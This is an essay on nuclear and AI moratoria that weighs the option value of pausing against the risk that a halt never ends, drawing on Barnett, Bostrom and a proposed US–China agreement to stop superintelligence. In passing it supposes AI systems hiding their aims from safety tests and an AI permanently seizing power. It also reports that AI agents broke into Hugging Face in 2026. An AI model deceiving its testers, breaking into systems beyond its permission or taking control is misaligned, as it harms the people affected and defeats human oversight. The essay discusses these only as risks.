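Japan could reverse its halt for up to 33 reactors because their owners maintained them in working order and kept the right to apply for a restart. But the restarts have been slow. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, the first reactor that Fukushima's owner TEPCO has restarted, came back in January 2026 after 13 years and 10 months. A second reactor at the site will restart more than a year late because TEPCO fell behind in building an anti-terrorism facility, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

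The trust that a restart depends on can also break down. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), an article on Nippon.com, reports that Chubu Electric falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. In September 2026 the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there, and its president and chairman resigned.

The Renewable Energy Institute's *Japan’s Nuclear Power Targets from Impossible (2030) to Hardly Achievable (2040)* estimates that safety reviews take nearly 14 years on average for all the reactors that have applied to restart, counting forecasts for those still waiting. The institute promotes renewable energy, but the long gap at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fits its estimate. Japan's existing reactors are 35 years old on average, so many will have spent a large part of their working lives switched off. A law in force since June 2025 partly compensates for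 this by excluding idle years from the 60-year limit on operation.

Japan's government also changed its policy in February 2025, dropping a pledge, repeated in every energy plan since 2014, to reduce the country's dependence on nuclear power as far as possible. It now aims to get about 20 percent of Japan's electricity from reactors in 2040. The World Nuclear Association considers the long gap in building new reactors one of the country's weaknesses.

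Spain may change course before its reactors close, which would be far cheaper than doing so afterwards. In 2019 it decided to shut down its reactors, which supply about a fifth of its electricity. Conservative parties won the general election on 29 November 2026, and Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) reports that pro-nuclear parties are set to lead the country. Energy did not decide the election. The new government could keep the plants open by changing the closure timetable while they still have staff, suppliers and licences.

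### Contaminated land and long-lived waste

Nuclear accidents also leave lasting damage. Fifteen years after the Fukushima accident, the clean-up is still under way. The main long-lived contaminant on land after a reactor accident is caesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, leaving about a tenth after a century. Crews can make land usable sooner by stripping off the topsoil, so for most places the loss is long but not permanent, though an evacuee in her sixties may never go home.

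Spent fuel stays dangerous for far longer because it contains plutonium-239, which takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. Neither Germany nor Japan has a permanent store. No German community has agreed to host one, so the country's waste sits in temporary buildings near the reactors. In Japan, the cooling pools at three plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will be full within five years, and the government is considering a remote Pacific island for a permanent store, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*.

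Closing reactors leads to deaths and running them leaves waste, so irreversible harm on one side is not enough to decide the matter. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the right to life and the precautionary principle oblige states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction. Under the precautionary principle, governments should not delay preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if waiting could have irreversible consequences. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected to strict versions of the principle because precautions can cause irreversible harm too. A country that gives up reactors may burn more coal. If the principle forbids every choice that might do lasting damage, it forbids both building a reactor and closing it. Regulating AI need not mean halting it, so the objection applies less to Druzin and colleagues than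 to someone who would stop AI whatever the consequences.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a more exact way to weigh irreversible choices. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a piece of wild land that a developer could build on now or later. If people will learn more about the land's value, waiting is worth more than a simple comparison of expected gains suggests, because building would destroy the wilderness permanently. This extra value of waiting is called option value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

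Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of being safe, which would bring a gain of 10, and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would bring a loss of 60. Going ahead is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3.

A society could instead pause at a cost of 3, find out which kind of technology it has, and build it only if it is safe. This is worth

0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6,

so the pause is twice as good as going ahead.

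But the calculation assumes that the pause will end if the news is good. Let q be the chance that nobody ever lifts it. In that case society pays the 3 and gets nothing, so the pause is worth

(1 − q) × 6 + q × (−3) = 6 − 9q.

This is more than 3 only if q is below one third. The German moratorium had the outcome that q stands for, since the safety commission's finding was reassuring but the eight reactors stayed shut. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours whichever choice keeps more options open, and a halt that is hard to lift may not be that choice.

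A pause may also fail to settle the question. Let r be the chance that it reveals the truth, and suppose that otherwise society goes ahead knowing no more than before. If the pause always ends, it is worth 6r.

| Chance that the pause reveals the truth (r) | Worth of a pause that always ends | Highest q at which pausing is no worse than going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 33% |
| 75% | 4.5 | 20% |
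| 50% | 3 | 0% |
| 25% | 1.5 | None |

Test errors also reduce the value of a pause. If the tests during the pause miss a fifth of dangerous technologies and wrongly reject a fifth of safe ones, the pause is worth exactly 3, the same as going ahead. Tests would miss a larger share of dangerous AI systems if those systems hid their aims.

A pause can be worthwhile even without new information about the danger if researchers use the time to reduce it. In the example, a pause that always ends is better than going ahead if it cuts the chance of disaster from 10 percent to below about 5.7 percent. Bostrom's and Gan's models of AI delay rely mostly on this kind of benefit.

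### Could an AI pause become indefinite?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a temporary halt to training more capable AI could easily become a lasting one. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that laws with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. If every such ban counts as a pause, the chance that a pause becomes indefinite once it has begun must be at least as high. At his upper figure, that chance would be well above the one-third limit in the example.

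He divides past moratoria into two groups. Some ended fairly soon, such as the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research and the US halt to funding for some risky virus experiments from 2014 to 2017. Others hardened into bans, such as those on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit. He also puts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to the 1963 treaty, in the second group. It is a poor example, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the treaty left underground tests legal. He chose these cases to illustrate two patterns, so they cannot show how often a moratorium becomes permanent.

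His reasons for expecting an AI pause to last are better evidence than the list. If people fear that an AI will hide its intentions, developers may be unable to prove that a system is safe, and a rule that demands proof could stay in force for decades. Like Bostrom, he expects progress to jump when a pause ends. The jump would grow with each year of waiting, which might make governments more reluctant to lift the pause. A halt to nuclear construction instead makes a restart slower, because builders lose their skills.

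But Barnett also argues that an indefinite pause would be very hard to maintain. Countries have failed to eliminate tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban could gain far more than a tax haven does. He thinks training a human-level AI may eventually take only about 10²⁴ calculations, an amount of computing that cost roughly $1 million when he wrote. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, which could damage institutions long after the pause ended.

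Critics replied that governments would almost certainly give up the pause before accepting such a state. If so, q is low, but the pause may end before anyone has learned much or made AI safer. In the example, a pause that ends this way is worth 0, compared with 3 for going ahead.

### A delay can end, but extinction can't

People who favour a halt reply that a mistaken pause is much easier to correct than a mistaken launch. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think humanity would probably survive most disasters AI might cause, including mass unemployment, cyberattacks and wars. They make an exception for an AI that could permanently take power from people, because nobody would be left able to correct the mistake. They also expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in systems that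 powerful, so developers could not learn from a first failure as reactor engineers learned from Three Mile Island.

Ending a pause on AI would not bring back people who died waiting for a treatment that AI would have found sooner. Pausing and going ahead can both cause deaths, so the choice between them has to depend on how many deaths each could cause and how likely those deaths are.

The worked example shows how much the size of the disaster matters. Keep the 10 percent risk and let the loss grow from 60.

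| Loss in a disaster | Worth of going ahead | When a pause that reveals the truth beats going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | If q is below 33% |
| 90 | 0 | If q is below 67% |
| 120 | −3 | Unless it is certain never to end |
| 600 | −51 | Always |

A permanent pause is worth −3, which is better than going ahead if the loss is above 120. In that case, the risk that a pause becomes permanent is not a reason to proceed. Barnett and the supporters of a halt therefore disagree less about how politics works than about whether going ahead is a good bet. Barnett's optimism rested partly on how well GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, seemed to understand and act on ordinary morality. That evidence has weakened since OpenAI's far more capable agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, although a break-in falls far short of a loss of control over AI in general.

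### How a worldwide halt would end

The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 has no end date. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

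It is hard to decide when the condition for ending the halt has been met. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, nobody can yet write a reliable test for ending the halt. They cite with approval a public statement from late 2025 calling for "broad scientific consensus" and strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence. Both are easier to recognise than safety, but a determined minority of scientists could hold up a consensus for years.

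An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues keep it small so that few governments have to agree to a change. This should make the halt easier to lift, but it also gives two rivals a great deal of influence. If either expected to lose a resumed race, it would have a reason to keep the halt in place.

The limits would probably have to tighten over time. The cap is 10²⁴ calculations, which Barnett thinks may eventually be enough for human-level AI. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the cap to keep improving as methods improve, so their agreement also restricts research into better methods and allows the coalition to change the caps. They acknowledge that the agreement would also mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing losses on industry and creating some openings for authoritarian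 rule, though they think fewer than the present course would.

A fixed end date would remove much of the risk of an indefinite halt, but the halt might end with the question unanswered. In the example, a halt that always ends on time but has only a 50 percent chance of revealing the truth is worth 3, the same as a halt that waits until the truth is known but has a one-in-three chance of never ending. A compromise would be to let the halt expire unless the council voted to renew it, and to publish in advance the results that would justify renewal. Japan's reactor reviews show the risk of relying on conditions alone, since they have taken about 14 years on average even with an experienced regulator and a familiar technology.

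### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes the philosophical case for accepting a very long delay. He argued that an advanced civilisation could spread to other stars and support vastly more people than are alive today, so every year of delay wastes an enormous number of possible lives. But the stars will last for billions of years, and if humanity could use them for one billion, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of that future. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save as much. Bostrom concluded that someone who wants the greatest total well-being should care far more about making technology safe than about making it arrive quickly.

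Barnett accepts that this argument has some intuitive force but objects to its assumptions. The argument treats two settled galaxies as exactly twice as good as one, gives no extra weight to people alive now, and does not discount the distant future. It also assumes that our descendants' civilisation would be just as valuable to us after a long delay. He finds this last assumption least convincing, because thousands of years of cultural change could replace our values as thoroughly as a badly designed AI could. Bostrom's own 2026 model, which counts only people now alive, supports far shorter delays.

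The 2003 argument is also less favourable to a pause than it first appears, because a permanent halt would lose the same future as extinction if humanity can reach the stars only with advanced AI. Suppose a pause would cut the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent. If the pause were certain to end, the chance of reaching that future would rise from 90 to 91 percent, but a chance of about 1.1 percent that it never ended would cancel the gain.

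In that calculation, though, "never" means for as long as the stars last, while the bans that worry Barnett might last decades or centuries. Germany's closed reactors may never run again, but a German government could still decide to build new ones in 2100. Even a thousand-year ban would make almost no difference on a scale of a billion years, so someone who accepts Bostrom's argument should worry about a ban only if it could make people permanently unable or unwilling to build advanced AI. But for people who are ill today, a thirty-year ban could be as final as a permanent one, because they might die before it ended.
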